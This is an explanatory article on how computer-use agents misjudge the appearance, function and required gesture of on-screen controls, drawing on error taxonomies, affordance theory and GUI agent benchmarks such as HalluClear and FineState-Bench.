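# How GUI agents misread the appearance, function and interaction of screen elements

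## What must a computer-use agent know about a control before acting on it?

A GUI agent, also called a computer-use agent, is an AI model that carries out tasks by reading a graphical interface and clicking, typing and giving other input. For example, if a user asks it to propose meeting dates by email, the agent uses the same windows and buttons in the mail program that a person would. Each item on the screen is an element. Elements that a user or agent can operate, such as buttons, switches, sliders and text fields, are controls.

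An agent can pick out the right control and still fail because it misjudges how the control looks, what it does or how to operate it. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an attribute error, one of its categories for the mistakes GUI agents make.

### One step, from screenshot to new screen

Suppose a user asks an agent to set the tint to +20 in a photo editor. The agent receives the instruction, a screenshot and a record of its previous actions. It typically writes out some reasoning first, noting that the tint slider is in the right-hand panel, is set to 0 and has to move right. Then it chooses an element, a gesture (the type of input, here a drag) and the coordinates at which to apply it. The editor moves the slider's thumb, the agent receives a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

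Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, put this cycle into standard notation. At time t the computer is in a state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t, such as a screenshot, and chooses an action a_t in the light of the instruction i and, in most current agents, the history h_t of earlier observations and actions:

a_t ~ π( · | o_t, i, h_t)

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule (usually partly random) that turns what the agent has seen into what it does. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions over a whole task. Jin and colleagues split each action into a type, such as "click", and parameters, such as coordinates or text, and an agent can get either one wrong while getting the other right.

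Grounding is the step between planning and acting, in which an agent turns a description of an element into a position on the screen. Sager and colleagues give the example of "click submit button", which has to become click(x,y) before software can execute it. An agent needs more information to use a slider than to click a button. Suppose a tint slider's track runs from x = 900 to x = 1100 pixels and covers values from −100 to +100, with the thumb at x = 1000. Each pixel is one unit of tint, so to set the tint to +20, the agent must drag the thumb to x = 1020 and release it there. Many agents shrink the screenshot first to save computation. At half size, the movement is ten pixels long, and an error of one pixel in the shrunken screenshot changes the tint by two units.

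*FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the part of a control that produces a requested setting, using 2,209 examples from desktop, web and mobile software. Each control has a "locate box" covering all of its visible area and an "interact box" covering the part that matters for reaching the requested setting. If an agent picks a point inside the locate box but outside the interact box, it has found the control but would not set it correctly. For drags, the benchmark counts only the release point, since that normally determines the result.

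The step therefore contains several separate questions, and each has its own way of going wrong.

| Question | Right answer for the tint slider | A wrong answer and its result |
|---|---|---|
| Which element is it? | The slider labelled "Tint" | The temperature slider above it; the wrong setting changes |
| What does it look like, and what state is it in? | A track with a thumb, standing at 0 | The agent reads the value as +20 and stops, with nothing done |
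| What does it do? | Shifts colours between green and magenta | The agent takes it for colour strength and uses it for the wrong job |
| Which gesture works it? | Dragging the thumb | A click on the thumb; nothing moves |
| Where does the gesture go? | From x = 1000 to x = 1020 | Release at x = 1050; the tint is +50 |

Finding the element and placing the gesture are matters of position, but the agent must also know the control's state, its function and which gesture to use. A test that only checks whether the agent pointed at the right element will miss errors in those three. The answers also depend on one another. A click needs one point, a drag needs two and an arrow key needs none, so the agent must choose the gesture before deciding where to place it. If a slider's thumb is at −30 but the agent believes it is at 0, the drag starts 30 pixels away from the thumb, and the misread state looks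 like bad aim.

A rule that suits one kind of control can fail on another. Jin and colleagues reprint the standard prompts for two small open models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GUI-Owl-7B. Both prompts include an instruction to click buttons, links, icons and similar elements in the centre, not on the edges. This works for a button, but clicking the centre of the tint slider would set it to 0, even if the task calls for a different value.

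### The list of permitted actions

An agent can only issue actions from a fixed list, its action space. Sager and colleagues sort action spaces into four kinds, and the tint slider looks different under each:

- With mouse, touch and keyboard actions, the agent drags from one pair of coordinates to another.
- With direct access to interface elements, it names the slider by an identifier and acts on that, without coordinates.
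- With task-tailored actions, a programmer has written a command such as "set tint" in advance.
- With executable code, the agent writes a short script that does the work.

Direct access was the most common choice among the 87 agents in a survey of work up to 2024. With direct access, the agent does not have to calculate pixel coordinates, but it needs an identifier for the element, and many desktop programs do not supply a usable one.

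The list of actions can also leave out the gesture a control needs. Jin and colleagues merged several datasets of recorded tasks into one common list of eleven actions, including click, long press, type and scroll. The list has no drag, and its scroll takes a direction but no starting point. An agent limited to these actions cannot drag the slider's thumb 20 pixels to the right. It can click the track at x = 1020, but that works only if the editor moves the thumb to the point clicked. The prompts for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GUI-Owl-7B include a swipe between two points, which would work. So when an agent clicks a slider it should have dragged, the first thing to check is whether a drag action was available.

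### What a screenshot leaves out

Sager and colleagues note that a screenshot may show only the application in front, while the computer's true state includes every running process. This condition, called partial observability, also applies to single controls. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026), in *TACTILE*, use the word "Send" as their example. A picture of the word usually does not show whether it belongs to an enabled button, whether that button supports a direct press command from other software, or which control will receive the keyboard's input next. A picture of the tint slider shows the thumb and perhaps a number, but it may not show whether the slider responds to arrow keys or whether the change will apply to one photo or to forty selected ones.

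If two states of the computer produce the same screenshot but call for different actions (perceptual aliasing), no policy that works from the screenshot alone can be right in both. Jin and colleagues therefore judge an agent against the best policy possible with the information it has. In practice, they approximate that policy with human experts who see only the same information. By this standard, an agent that drags a disabled slider has misread it only if the slider looked disabled or earlier steps had shown that it would not move.

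An agent can get some of the hidden facts from the accessibility tree, a structured list of a program's elements that operating systems and browsers keep for screen readers and similar aids. According to Liu and colleagues, an entry typically holds the element's role (button, text field), its name and value, its state (enabled, focused, selected), the actions it supports and its position. The entry for the tint slider might read "slider, Tint, value 0, enabled, can be raised or lowered". An agent that receives this does not have to infer the state or the gesture from a picture.

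Developers fill in these trees unevenly. Liu and colleagues warn that entries can be incomplete, stale or misleading, and that custom-drawn canvases, media timelines and image-only controls may need visual methods. A photo editor is likely to have such gaps. Sager and colleagues find that web pages and Android apps are fairly well structured, but that the Windows equivalent is often poor.

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from much the same facts. Sager and colleagues recommend screenshots with mouse and keyboard, because visual conventions vary less between applications than optional labels do. They cite Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, where agents working from text succeeded less than 10% of the time and agents using large vision models such as GPT-4V reached up to 38%. Those results date from 2023 and 2024, and the agents differed in more than their input, so they are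 weak evidence about today's models. Liu and colleagues would consult the accessibility tree first and fall back on recognised text and then on vision, as their tool layer, Tactile, does. For identifying a control's attributes, their order seems better wherever the control's entry in the tree is present and correct, because the agent can then read the attributes directly instead of inferring them from pixels. How often entries meet that condition varies by platform and has to be measured.

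### Affordances: what a thing allows and what it appears to allow

The idea that a control "offers" certain actions is older than graphical interfaces. The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, Gibson explains that an affordance is always relative to some creature. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height differs between a child and an adult. An affordance also exists whether or not anyone notices it. Someone who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway walks into it, because the door affords collision even when the light reaching the eye doesn't make that plain.

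The cognitive scientist Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in 1988 and spent the following decades trying to correct how designers used it. They had begun to say that they "put an affordance" on the screen whenever they drew a button. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, objects that a user can already click on every pixel, so the drawing only signals an action that was already possible. He also argues that holding down the mouse button and dragging a scroll bar is a learned convention that nothing in the device requires. The same applies to the tint slider. If that is right, an agent can't work out the gesture from the pixels alone, however closely it inspects them, and must have learned it in training, as a person learns it by using sliders.

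Norman (2008) proposed a separate word, "signifier", for any perceivable cue to what one can do. Norman (2013), in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, distinguishes signifiers from affordances with an imaginary restaurant app. Swiping up opens a restaurant's menu, but users never find it because nothing on the screen hints at the swipe, which is an affordance without a signifier. The same chapter defines an affordance as a relationship between an object's properties and an agent's capabilities, and explicitly counts machines and robots as agents. Taken literally, this means that a slider does not afford dragging to an agent with no drag in its action space.

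The most useful scheme for judging an agent's mistakes comes from Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, which separates whether an action is possible from whether anything perceptible suggests it. This gives three cases of interest:

- A **perceptible affordance** is possible and looks it. Gaver's example is the on-screen button drawn as if raised from the background, which people readily press.
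- A **hidden affordance** is possible and does not look it. Gaver describes a system whose buttons users could also move and edit. They pressed the buttons without being told to, but did not try the rest, since the buttons looked like solid, single objects.
- A **false affordance** looks possible and is not. Gaver's own case is a locked door whose handle suggests pulling. A screen counterpart would be a "Send" button that the program has disabled but still draws in its normal colours.

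(Where there is neither the possibility nor the suggestion of it, people usually do not think of the action at all.)

An agent that fails on a perceptible affordance has misread the screen. To recognize a hidden affordance, it needs information that isn't in the screenshot, which it can get from the accessibility tree, prior knowledge or trying the control. With a false affordance, the screen itself is misleading, and a careful person might make the same mistake.

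An agent can learn more about some controls by trying them than by looking at them once. Gaver uses the term "sequential affordances" for cases where one action reveals the next. The box in a Macintosh scroll bar looks as if it can be grabbed, but it becomes clear that it can be dragged only when it moves under the cursor. An agent can similarly test the tint slider by nudging the thumb and looking again, but it should not test "Send" by clicking it.

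### Testing one step or the whole task

An offline test gives the agent a stored screenshot and an instruction, asks for one action and compares it with a recorded correct one. Jin and colleagues score whether the action type matches, whether the point is in the right place, and whether the whole step succeeds. On AndroidControl, a collection of recorded Android tasks, the small 2025 agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 90.5% for place but only 73.9% for action type, even though it received a written instruction for each step. Its step success was 66.9%. The agent therefore lost more on action type than on aiming, but this doesn't establish that it misjudged how controls work, since waiting when it should have clicked also counts as a wrong type.

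Offline tests are known to mark valid steps as wrong when they differ from the recorded action. For example, if the recorded action is dragging a slider and the agent types 20 into the number box beside it, a strict comparison counts the step as an error. Jin and colleagues removed such cases by hand when they built their benchmark for judging errors, and they keep a separate label for valid actions that differ from the record. In FineState-Bench, the agent returns points on a still image, so the test can check the place and the intended setting, but not whether the agent would have clicked or dragged.

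In a live test, the agent operates running software and is scored on whether it finishes the task. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count the share of macOS tasks completed within 100 steps. An agent that clicks the thumb, sees nothing happen and then drags it would pass, although an offline test could have failed it for the click. Live tests are closer to what users care about but much worse for diagnosis. Liu and colleagues list outdated observations, ambiguous targets, coordinate conversion errors and unresponsive applications among the possible causes of a failed step, and a pass or fail result does not distinguish these from a misread control. A pass also does not prove that every control ended up as the user wanted, because a live test catches a tint of +50 only if it checks the tint.

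## What kinds of attribute errors are there?

Jin and colleagues identified the attribute error by sorting steps that agents had got wrong on two collections of recorded phone tasks, AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. The agents came from three open model families of 2025 (Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl). The researchers grouped similar failures and named four types of perception error (seeing the screen and placing actions on it) and four types of reasoning error.

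| Type | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PH.1 Screenshot state | Misjudges the condition of the screen as a whole | Starts acting while a news feed is still loading |
| PH.2 Element existence | Perceives an element that is not there | Clicks a "back arrow" in an empty corner |
| PH.3 Element attribute | Misjudges an element's appearance, function or interaction affordance | Clicks a slider that it has to slide |
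| PH.4 Element relation | Misjudges how elements relate to each other or to the screen | Picks the wrong cell in a grid of days and hours |
| RH.1 Instruction | Disregards an explicit instruction for the current step | Goes for the settings panel when told to click the first slide |
| RH.2 Context | Contradicts its permitted actions, its history or its own reasoning | Issues an action that is not on the list |
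| RH.3 Logic | Draws a conclusion that does not follow | Decides to go back in order to reach meeting details that do not lie that way |
| RH.4 Fact | Makes up a fact about the world outside the interface | Takes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

A ninth label, "no fatal hallucination", covers correct steps and steps where the agent makes a slip in its reasoning but corrects it, or where the slip doesn't affect the action. For example, a step gets this label if the agent calls a green button blue but still clicks the correct button.

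Jin and colleagues based their groups on classifications from other fields as well as on the failures. One classification came from *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models that describe pictures. It sorts errors about objects into category (the object is absent or is something else), attribute and relation. Describing pale blossoms as pink is an attribute error, and so is miscounting them. Jin and colleagues equate their existence type with the survey's category type and keep the other two names. They broaden "attribute" to include function and interaction affordance, because a control has a purpose and a way of working as well as a look.

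*Exposing and Evaluating Hallucinations for GUI Grounding* sorts grounding errors into two types, choosing a distractor and inventing an element. Misreading a colour might count as the first type. But an agent that clicks the correct slider instead of dragging it has made no grounding error, so a classification built only for grounding doesn't need a type for that mistake.

Both of Jin and colleagues' collections come from phones, so the failures could not include desktop gestures such as right-clicking and hovering. The definition of an attribute error is broad enough to cover these gestures, but the examples behind it mostly involve tapping, long-pressing and scrolling.

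### When a bad action counts as a hallucination

A vision model is usually said to hallucinate when its text does not match the picture. Jin and colleagues define the term by the agent's choice of action instead. Let s̃_t stand for everything the agent has to go on at step t: the screenshot, the instruction and the history. An action a_t counts as hallucinated if two conditions hold:

π(a_t | s̃_t) > π(a* | s̃_t)

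Q(s̃_t, a*) − Q(s̃_t, a_t) > δ

Q(s̃_t, a) is the value of action a, meaning the expected reward if the agent takes it now and then follows the best policy possible with the same information. The action with the highest value is a*, and δ is a tolerance greater than zero. In words, the agent gives an action a higher probability than a*, even though that action's value is lower by more than δ.

This example uses the tint slider again, with invented numbers. The value of an action is the chance of completing the task within a tight step limit, and δ is 0.10.

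| Action | Value | Probability the agent gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Drag the thumb to +20 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Type 20 into the number box | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Click the thumb | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Declare the task finished | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Clicking the thumb is a hallucinated action because the agent prefers it to dragging (0.55 against 0.30) and its value falls short by 0.25, which exceeds the tolerance. Declaring the task finished is far worse, but the agent prefers dragging to it, so it fails the first condition and does not count even if a random draw produces it. If the agent had favoured the number box, that action would have failed the second condition because its shortfall of 0.02 is within the tolerance.

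Errors that an agent makes only because it can't see the information it needs do not count either. Suppose a photo app shows two unlabelled icons. Among apps that look exactly like this one, the left icon shares the photo in 70% of cases and the right icon in the other 30%. The agent gets one tap and scores 1 if it shares the photo, so tapping the left icon has a value of 0.7 and tapping the right one 0.3. An agent that taps the left icon fails in 30% of these apps, but its shortfall is zero even then, because no action had a higher value given what it could see. Someone who could read the app's code would always score 1, so the gap between 0.7 and 1 is due to information missing from the screen.

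A successful step can also involve a hallucination. An agent that favours the icon on the right hallucinates even in an app where that icon happens to work, because it had no grounds for the choice. A classification that starts from failed steps will miss these lucky guesses.

Nobody calculates these values for real software. Instead, human experts stand in for the best policy and label one step at a time. Their labels can differ from the formula's result, especially for attribute errors. If a test allows a hundred steps, one useless click on a slider does little harm. Its value might be 0.94, so it would not be a hallucination under the formula, though an annotator looking at that step would probably still mark it as one. The formula also doesn't identify causes. A badly aimed drag and a misread switch can both satisfy it, so diagnosing the error requires the eight types.

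### Appearance, functional role and interaction affordance

An element's **appearance** consists of its colour, shape, icon, text and any visible signs of its state. An agent told to click the blue button makes an appearance error if it misjudges the colour and clicks the grey button next to it. Signs of this error include an action that conflicts with the instruction's visual description, or a false description of the element in the agent's written reasoning.

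Jin and colleagues found such errors relatively infrequent. They attribute this to users mostly naming a target by what it does, so that agents seldom have to match a visual description. Older evidence from Pasupat, Jiang and colleagues (2018) supports the premise. For *Mapping natural language commands to web elements*, they asked crowdworkers to write commands for elements on archived home pages. In a sample of 200 commands, 18% described a goal, such as "change language", and only 2% described a property of the element, such as "click blue button". Visual descriptions were rare even though the workers earned a bonus for avoiding an element's exact wording, which should have encouraged them. But home pages consist largely of text links, and people may phrase commands differently for a photo editor full of icons.

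People describe how something looks when that is the easiest way to point it out. In *UI-Ins*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of closing a window, which a person might request as "click the red X", "close the file manager", "the button in the top-right corner" or "get rid of this screen". They also rewrote the instructions of ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding elements in professional software, in these four styles. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B found targets substantially more often from descriptions of appearance, function or intent than from the original instructions. So when one model plans and another finds the target, the planner has good reason to describe how things look, regardless of how users tend to phrase requests.

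Another problem with the explanation is that the user's wording affects how often an appearance error becomes visible, not how often it happens. An agent asked to open the notifications must still recognize the bell icon. If it mistakes the bell for a light bulb and moves on, an annotator may see only that it failed to find the notifications button and label this a function error. Mislabelling therefore likely accounts for some of the rarity of appearance errors.

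**Functional role** is what an element does when someone operates it. *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, that had to add a note to a document. The agent did not know that the "View" button gave access to the notes pane, and it kept inserting comments and text boxes. It failed in all 32 attempts, but could do the task when the researchers supplied the missing knowledge. Not knowing the button's role was clearly part of the problem, though the researchers also attribute the failure partly to not knowing the order of steps.

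Function errors can be hard to spot because the agent may use a suitable gesture, hit its chosen control accurately and give a plausible reason, even though the control does something the user did not ask for. Jin and colleagues also count it as an attribute error when the agent passes over the control it needs, if that control was on the screen and the agent failed to recognize it as the target.

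**Interaction affordance** is the way an element can be operated. In this type of error, the agent finds the right element but uses the wrong gesture. In Jin and colleagues' main example, the task is to adjust the tint in a photo editor. The agent gets to the right region but clicks the most conspicuous button there instead of sliding the control. Jin and colleagues also report agents clicking where the interface requires a long press. On most phones, for instance, tapping an app's icon opens the app, while holding it brings up a menu.

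These two examples have different symptoms. A click on a slider's thumb usually does nothing, so the next screenshot looks the same as the last. A click in place of a long press often does something else, which may open an unexpected screen. In a log of the agent's actions, both errors appear as the wrong action type at the right position.

Jin and colleagues call all three attributes "intrinsic properties" of the element. The term fits colour and shape, but an affordance in Norman's sense also depends on what the agent can do. If an agent with no drag action clicks a slider's thumb, the click doesn't show that it misjudged the slider.

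### A greyed-out button and a switch that is already on

Errors with ordinary controls can be hard to place under a single one of these headings. Suppose an agent clicks a greyed-out "Send" button and waits for the message to go. It may have missed the grey, which is an error of appearance. Or it may have seen the grey without knowing that this conventionally marks a disabled button. It would then have misjudged what a click could achieve, which is an error of affordance. In both cases it was right about the function, since the button does send messages when it is enabled. If the button is disabled because the address field is empty, the agent may also have misjudged the state of the whole form.

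The click looks the same in every case. The agent's written reasoning may help to tell the cases apart, if it reflects what actually led to the click. The cause matters because the remedies differ. A sharper screenshot could help an agent that didn't notice the grey, but not one that doesn't know what grey means.

Jin and colleagues' labels do not separate errors about appearance from errors about affordance. Their annotators can attach up to three error types to a step, so they can mark it as both an attribute error and a screenshot-state error, but the attribute type has no subtypes. Confusing appearance with affordance therefore doesn't affect the counts, though developers also can't use the counts to decide which of the two to work on.

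The same wrong tap on a switch can have different causes. Suppose a user asks an agent to turn on Bluetooth when it is already on, and the agent taps the switch and turns it off. The agent found the right element and used the right gesture, but it may have misread the switch as off, which would be an appearance error. It may instead have read the switch correctly but assumed that a tap always turns it on rather than reversing its state, which would be a function error. Or it may have tapped without checking whether the switch was on, which is closer to a reasoning error than to a misreading.

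The effect of tapping a switch depends on its current state. The annotation instructions in *See, Think, Act* (2025), a study of switches and similar controls, require both the state before the click and the state expected after it. They describe the action as a change from one to the other, such as turning Bluetooth on by changing its switch from "Disabled" to "Enabled". An agent that misreads the current state will therefore also be wrong about what its next tap will do, even if it understands how switches work.

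Shi and colleagues separate knowledge of an element's state, such as enabled or disabled, from knowledge of its function, and treat knowledge of gestures and their effects as a third category. Eleven of the twelve models they tested scored lower on state than on function. This is a reason to report the two scores separately, though it doesn't prove that they measure separate skills, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty.

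Two later classifications of agents' failures make a similar distinction. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) assigns each type of failure to a stage of the agent's work. Misunderstanding the visible state belongs to perception, while "hidden operation blindness" belongs to working out which actions are possible. Wrongly treating a filter as already applied would be a perception failure. *GUITAR* (2026) likewise separates failures of state perception from failures of interaction knowledge, and its state category includes agents that fail to detect what their own last action changed. For example, an agent that turns Bluetooth on but misses the change can tap the switch again and turn it off.

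The three attributes are enough to describe an error on a control that always looks and behaves the same way. For a switch, or a button that is sometimes disabled, a useful description also includes the state the agent believed the control was in.

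## How does misreading an element differ from failing to find it?

Suppose a user asks an agent to open the "Layers" menu in a map app, and the agent taps a patch of map instead. It may have recognized the Layers button but aimed badly, mistaken something else for the button, or never noticed the button. The log shows a tap at the same wrong coordinates in all three cases, so anyone labelling the error has to infer the cause from where the tap landed and what the agent wrote beforehand.

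Jin and colleagues wrote a protocol for labelling these errors, building it rule by rule from individual failures. Annotators join labels with "and" when a step contains separate errors, and with "or" when it contains one error but they can't tell which type it is.

### A procedure for labelling a wrong action

The protocol is a catalogue of error types, but an annotator can apply its rules as a series of questions about one step:

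1. Was the action wrong at all? A row in a list may have a text label, an icon and an arrow that all open the same page. An agent that clicks the icon has made no error, even if the recorded click was on the label.
2. Does the agent's reasoning refer to an element that isn't on the screen? If so, this is an existence error. If the reasoning refers to a real element, the agent more likely misread something or misplaced the click.
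3. Did the click land on nothing? A click on empty space is usually a relation error. In one example, an agent means to click a "three dots" icon and hits the blank area near it. A simple program labels clicks outside the screen as relation errors, and annotators then check them for other errors.
4. Did the click land on a different element? Then the label depends on how the reasoning described the target. If it only named the target, the error could be one of attribute, relation or context (here, an action that doesn't follow from the agent's own reasoning). If it also described the target correctly, annotators drop the attribute label.
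5. Did the agent operate the right element with the wrong gesture? This is an attribute error.
6. Did the agent pass over a target that was visible? This is an attribute error too, for reasons that need a closer look below.

Some cases are ambiguous. For instance, an agent solving a CAPTCHA might select a tile with no cars when asked for the tiles that contain them. This is an attribute error if the picture is treated as a single screen element whose contents the agent misread, but an existence error if it is treated as a photograph in which the agent saw a car that isn't there.

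An agent can also misread the state of the whole screen, which a single element often displays. In such cases, Jin and colleagues classify the error by whether a user would operate that element to change the state. Tapping a loading spinner does not make the page load, so an agent that starts work while the spinner is turning has made a screenshot-state error. Pressing a play/pause button does change the state it shows, so misreading the button is an attribute error, although annotators may add the screenshot-state label as well.

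This test doesn't fit all of the protocol's own examples. When an agent types into a text field it hasn't clicked, Jin and colleagues count this as both a screenshot-state error and a context error, because the action history also shows that the click is missing. But only that field lacks keyboard focus, and clicking it would fix this, so by their test it looks like an attribute error. The disabled "Send" button fits poorly for a different reason. The agent clicks it to change the screen, but the click changes nothing.

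### What the written reasoning can rule out

The protocol includes two versions of the "Layers" failure. In one, the agent writes that it will click the "Layers" button but clicks an unrelated part of the map, without saying anything more about the button. Annotators label this "attribute or relation or context". The agent may have had the wrong idea of what the button looks like, recognized the button but misplaced the click, or produced an action largely unrelated to its reasoning.

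In the other version, the agent also describes the button's shape correctly, then clicks a different wrong part of the map. Jin and colleagues infer that it had identified the button, at least as a concept. They rule out an attribute error, which leaves "relation or context" as the possible cause.

An agent can describe the shape of a "Layers" button correctly without having located it on the screen, because it may have learned in training what such buttons usually look like. It may also have mistaken some other mark on the map for the button, in which case it misread that mark. Nor does a correct description of the shape show whether the agent understood the button's function or the gesture it needs. Details that the agent could only have got from this screenshot, such as the button's position below a compass, would be better evidence that it found the button.

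An agent may describe an element accurately but make little use of that description when it acts. *MM-OPD* (2026), a study of how models use what they see, gives an example of a model that writes out the relevant values from an image in the right order and then reasons from the wrong ones. A correct description therefore shows that the agent put the information into text, but not that it used the information to choose where to click.

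Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured how often reasoning and action part ways in phone agents. Let c_n be the agent's written reasoning at step n, f(c_n) the action that this reasoning implies, a_n the action that the agent actually issues and a*_n the recorded correct action. Over N steps, they define two rates:

Execution gap = (number of steps where f(c_n) = a*_n but a_n ≠ a*_n) / N

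Reasoning gap = (number of steps where f(c_n) ≠ a*_n but a_n = a*_n) / N

The execution gap is the share of steps where the reasoning is right but the action is wrong, as in the second "Layers" case. The reasoning gap is the share where the action is right even though the reasoning supported a different one.

Dong and colleagues tested six models from the AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl families on three collections of phone tasks. In 14 of the 18 combinations of model and collection, the reasoning was correct more often than the action. On AndroidControl, even the largest UI-TARS models, which have 72 billion parameters, reasoned correctly but took the wrong action in more than 10% of steps. On another collection, AITZ, AgentCPM-GUI and UI-TARS more often took the right action when their reasoning implied a different one. Dong and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the models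 learned in training. If the stated reasoning doesn't determine these correct actions, it may not explain the models' errors either.

The execution gap can include more than aiming errors because of how the researchers worked out f(c_n). They gave the agent's reasoning, the screenshot and the action history to another model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which predicted the action. If the agent writes only "click Layers", the second model can find the button itself, so the step counts as correct reasoning even if the agent did not know what the button looked like. The execution gap therefore includes steps whose reasoning is too vague to rule out an attribute error under Jin and colleagues' protocol.

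### Why an overlooked target counts as a misread one

Suppose an agent has to share a photo. The share icon is in plain view, but the agent never mentions it and opens a menu instead. Jin and colleagues classify this as an attribute error. They consider but reject two other classifications, an existence error in reverse, since the agent treats something present as absent, and a failure to take in the screen as a whole.

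They argue that the agent has a clear idea from the instruction of what to look for. It comes across the right element while scanning the screen but misjudges its attributes, so it doesn't recognize the element as its target. It then acts as if the element were invisible and settles for a substitute. They call this "targeted misidentification" and contrast it with inventing an element, where the agent disregards the screenshot altogether.

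This account rests on their reading of failed steps, illustrated with one case. But an agent that never registered the share icon would behave the same way and leave the same written reasoning. It is also partly a metaphor to say that an agent goes over the screen. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, typically encodes the whole screenshot before it writes anything, rather than inspecting icons one by one as a person might.

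Research on how such models answer questions about images gives the argument some support. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) finds that models often direct their attention (the internal weighting of different parts of the input) to the region that holds the right evidence and still answer wrongly. Highlighting those regions improved the answers without further training. An agent could therefore plausibly process the share icon and still fail to act on it. But the study describes models that perceive the evidence and don't use it, which is different from misreading it.

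Other evidence points the opposite way. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six examples in which models made errors such as denying visible objects or misreading colours, with more than 99% confidence. Their answers barely changed when the researchers removed the relevant part of the image. The models seem to have answered without using that part, which is closer to ignoring an element than to misreading it. One of the three models was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also made some of the failures on which Jin and colleagues based their classification. However, there are only six examples, which the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, and answering a question about an image is a different task from operating software.

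A distinction from *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) helps to separate the possibilities. Let e(I) be the evidence that a model extracts from an image I. In a perceptual failure, e(I) lacks the fact on which the decision depends. In a process failure, e(I) contains that fact, but the model's answer doesn't follow from it. Applied to the share icon, this gives three explanations:

- The agent did not register the icon, so nothing about it is in e(I). This is a perceptual failure.
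- The agent registered the icon but took it for something else, such as a download button. This is also a perceptual failure, and the only one of the three that fits Jin and colleagues' argument.
- The agent recognized the icon and chose the menu anyway. This is a process failure.

If the written reasoning never mentions the icon, an annotator cannot tell these cases apart, and all of them count as attribute errors under the rule. It would help to mark the icon and ask the agent what the icon does. A wrong answer would support the misreading explanation, while a right answer would suggest that the agent could read the icon but had not noticed or used it, although marking an icon also makes it easier to read. Erasing the icon and running the step again would be less informative, because an agent that had dismissed the icon as a download button would probably open the menu again, just like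 one that had never noticed it.

The rule therefore makes "attribute error" a wider category than its name suggests. It is also unclear how consistently the final counts follow the rule, since vision-language models do the large-scale labelling. The instructions that Jin and colleagues print for these models define attribute errors by appearance, function and affordance and do not mention overlooked targets. The accompanying worked examples, which the paper omits for space, may cover them. The instructions also tell the models to report only the first error they encounter, so an "attribute or relation" case is labelled as one or the other.

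### The brightness slider

In another case from Jin and colleagues, an agent has to raise the brightness but clicks the icon at the end of the slider instead of the track. They give this step both an attribute and a relation label. If the slider is a single control, the agent found it but did not understand how to operate it, and clicked its most conspicuous part. The agent also missed how the icon relates to the track beside it, where tapping to the right of the icon would have moved the setting to that point.

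This last detail distinguishes the case from the tint slider, which the agent had to slide. If tapping the brightness track works, the agent's gesture was acceptable and only the position was wrong. The attribute label then applies only if the icon is treated as part of the slider. If the icon is a separate element, the agent clicked the wrong element, and annotators would have to look at its reasoning, as with the "Layers" button. The screenshot doesn't show whether the icon is part of the slider, because designers group icons and tracks in different ways.

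FineState-Bench avoids this question by using two boxes. If the larger box, around the whole control, includes the icon, the agent found the control but missed the useful part of it. This describes the failure without claiming anything about what the agent understood, but someone still has to decide where the larger box ends.

### Where other schemes draw the line

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* defines a grounding error more narrowly than the everyday idea of missing a target. The agent must intend the correct visible target and choose a compatible type of action, and then miss. An agent that clicks a slider it should have dragged fails the second condition, and no other category clearly takes the case:

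- "Visual state misunderstanding" doesn't fit if the agent read the slider's current value correctly.
- "Hidden operation blindness" covers operations that aren't visible until another action reveals them, and its examples include a "non-obvious" drag. Whether dragging a slider is non-obvious is debatable.
- "Cognitive failure" includes choosing the wrong action despite sufficient visible information. This may be the closest fit, but it puts a wrong gesture together with misunderstanding the user's goal.

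The instructions for the model that assigns the labels omit the condition about a compatible action type and count any action that "misses or fails to activate" the correct target as a grounding error. A click on a slider's thumb fails to activate it, so the model could reasonably label this a grounding error after all. The scheme allows several labels for one failure, so the model doesn't have to choose just one, but the result doesn't show which label describes the cause.

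*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval, which tests whether agents notice and recover from their own mistakes. Its "incorrect UI element" category covers using the wrong element when the correct one was available, often because the two have similar meanings. "Grounding failure" covers a correctly specified action that the agent executes inaccurately, for example with imprecise coordinates or a bad drag. In principle, these categories separate choosing the wrong element from failing to act accurately on the right one.

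One example from Bu and colleagues could be either a misreading or a failure to locate the button. An agent trying to set double line spacing in a word processor repeatedly clicks buttons next to the right one, which they label "incorrect UI element". But an agent that knew the right button and aimed slightly to one side would produce the same clicks. A small aiming error lands on a neighbouring button in a crowded toolbar but on empty space in a sparse one, so if annotators go by what the click hit, the label depends partly on the screen's layout.

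*CUADebug*, a framework for diagnosing failed runs, has the most explicit rule for separating the two. Misunderstanding what is visible is a perception error, while understanding it but using the wrong location or kind of interaction is a grounding and interaction error. The framework also has separate labels for wrong gestures and for overlooking visible information, so an overlooked element doesn't have to be classed as misread.

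Some errors are hard to classify even with a clear rule. In one *CUADebug* example, an agent has to turn barely visible slide numbers red. It clicks once to select the text, but this selects the surrounding frame instead. Human annotators call this a wrong target, but "wrong gesture" would also have been defensible, because *CUADebug* notes that single and double clicks lead to different states here.

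The table applies the four schemes to the same failures. Where a scheme doesn't name a case, the table gives the category with the closest definition.

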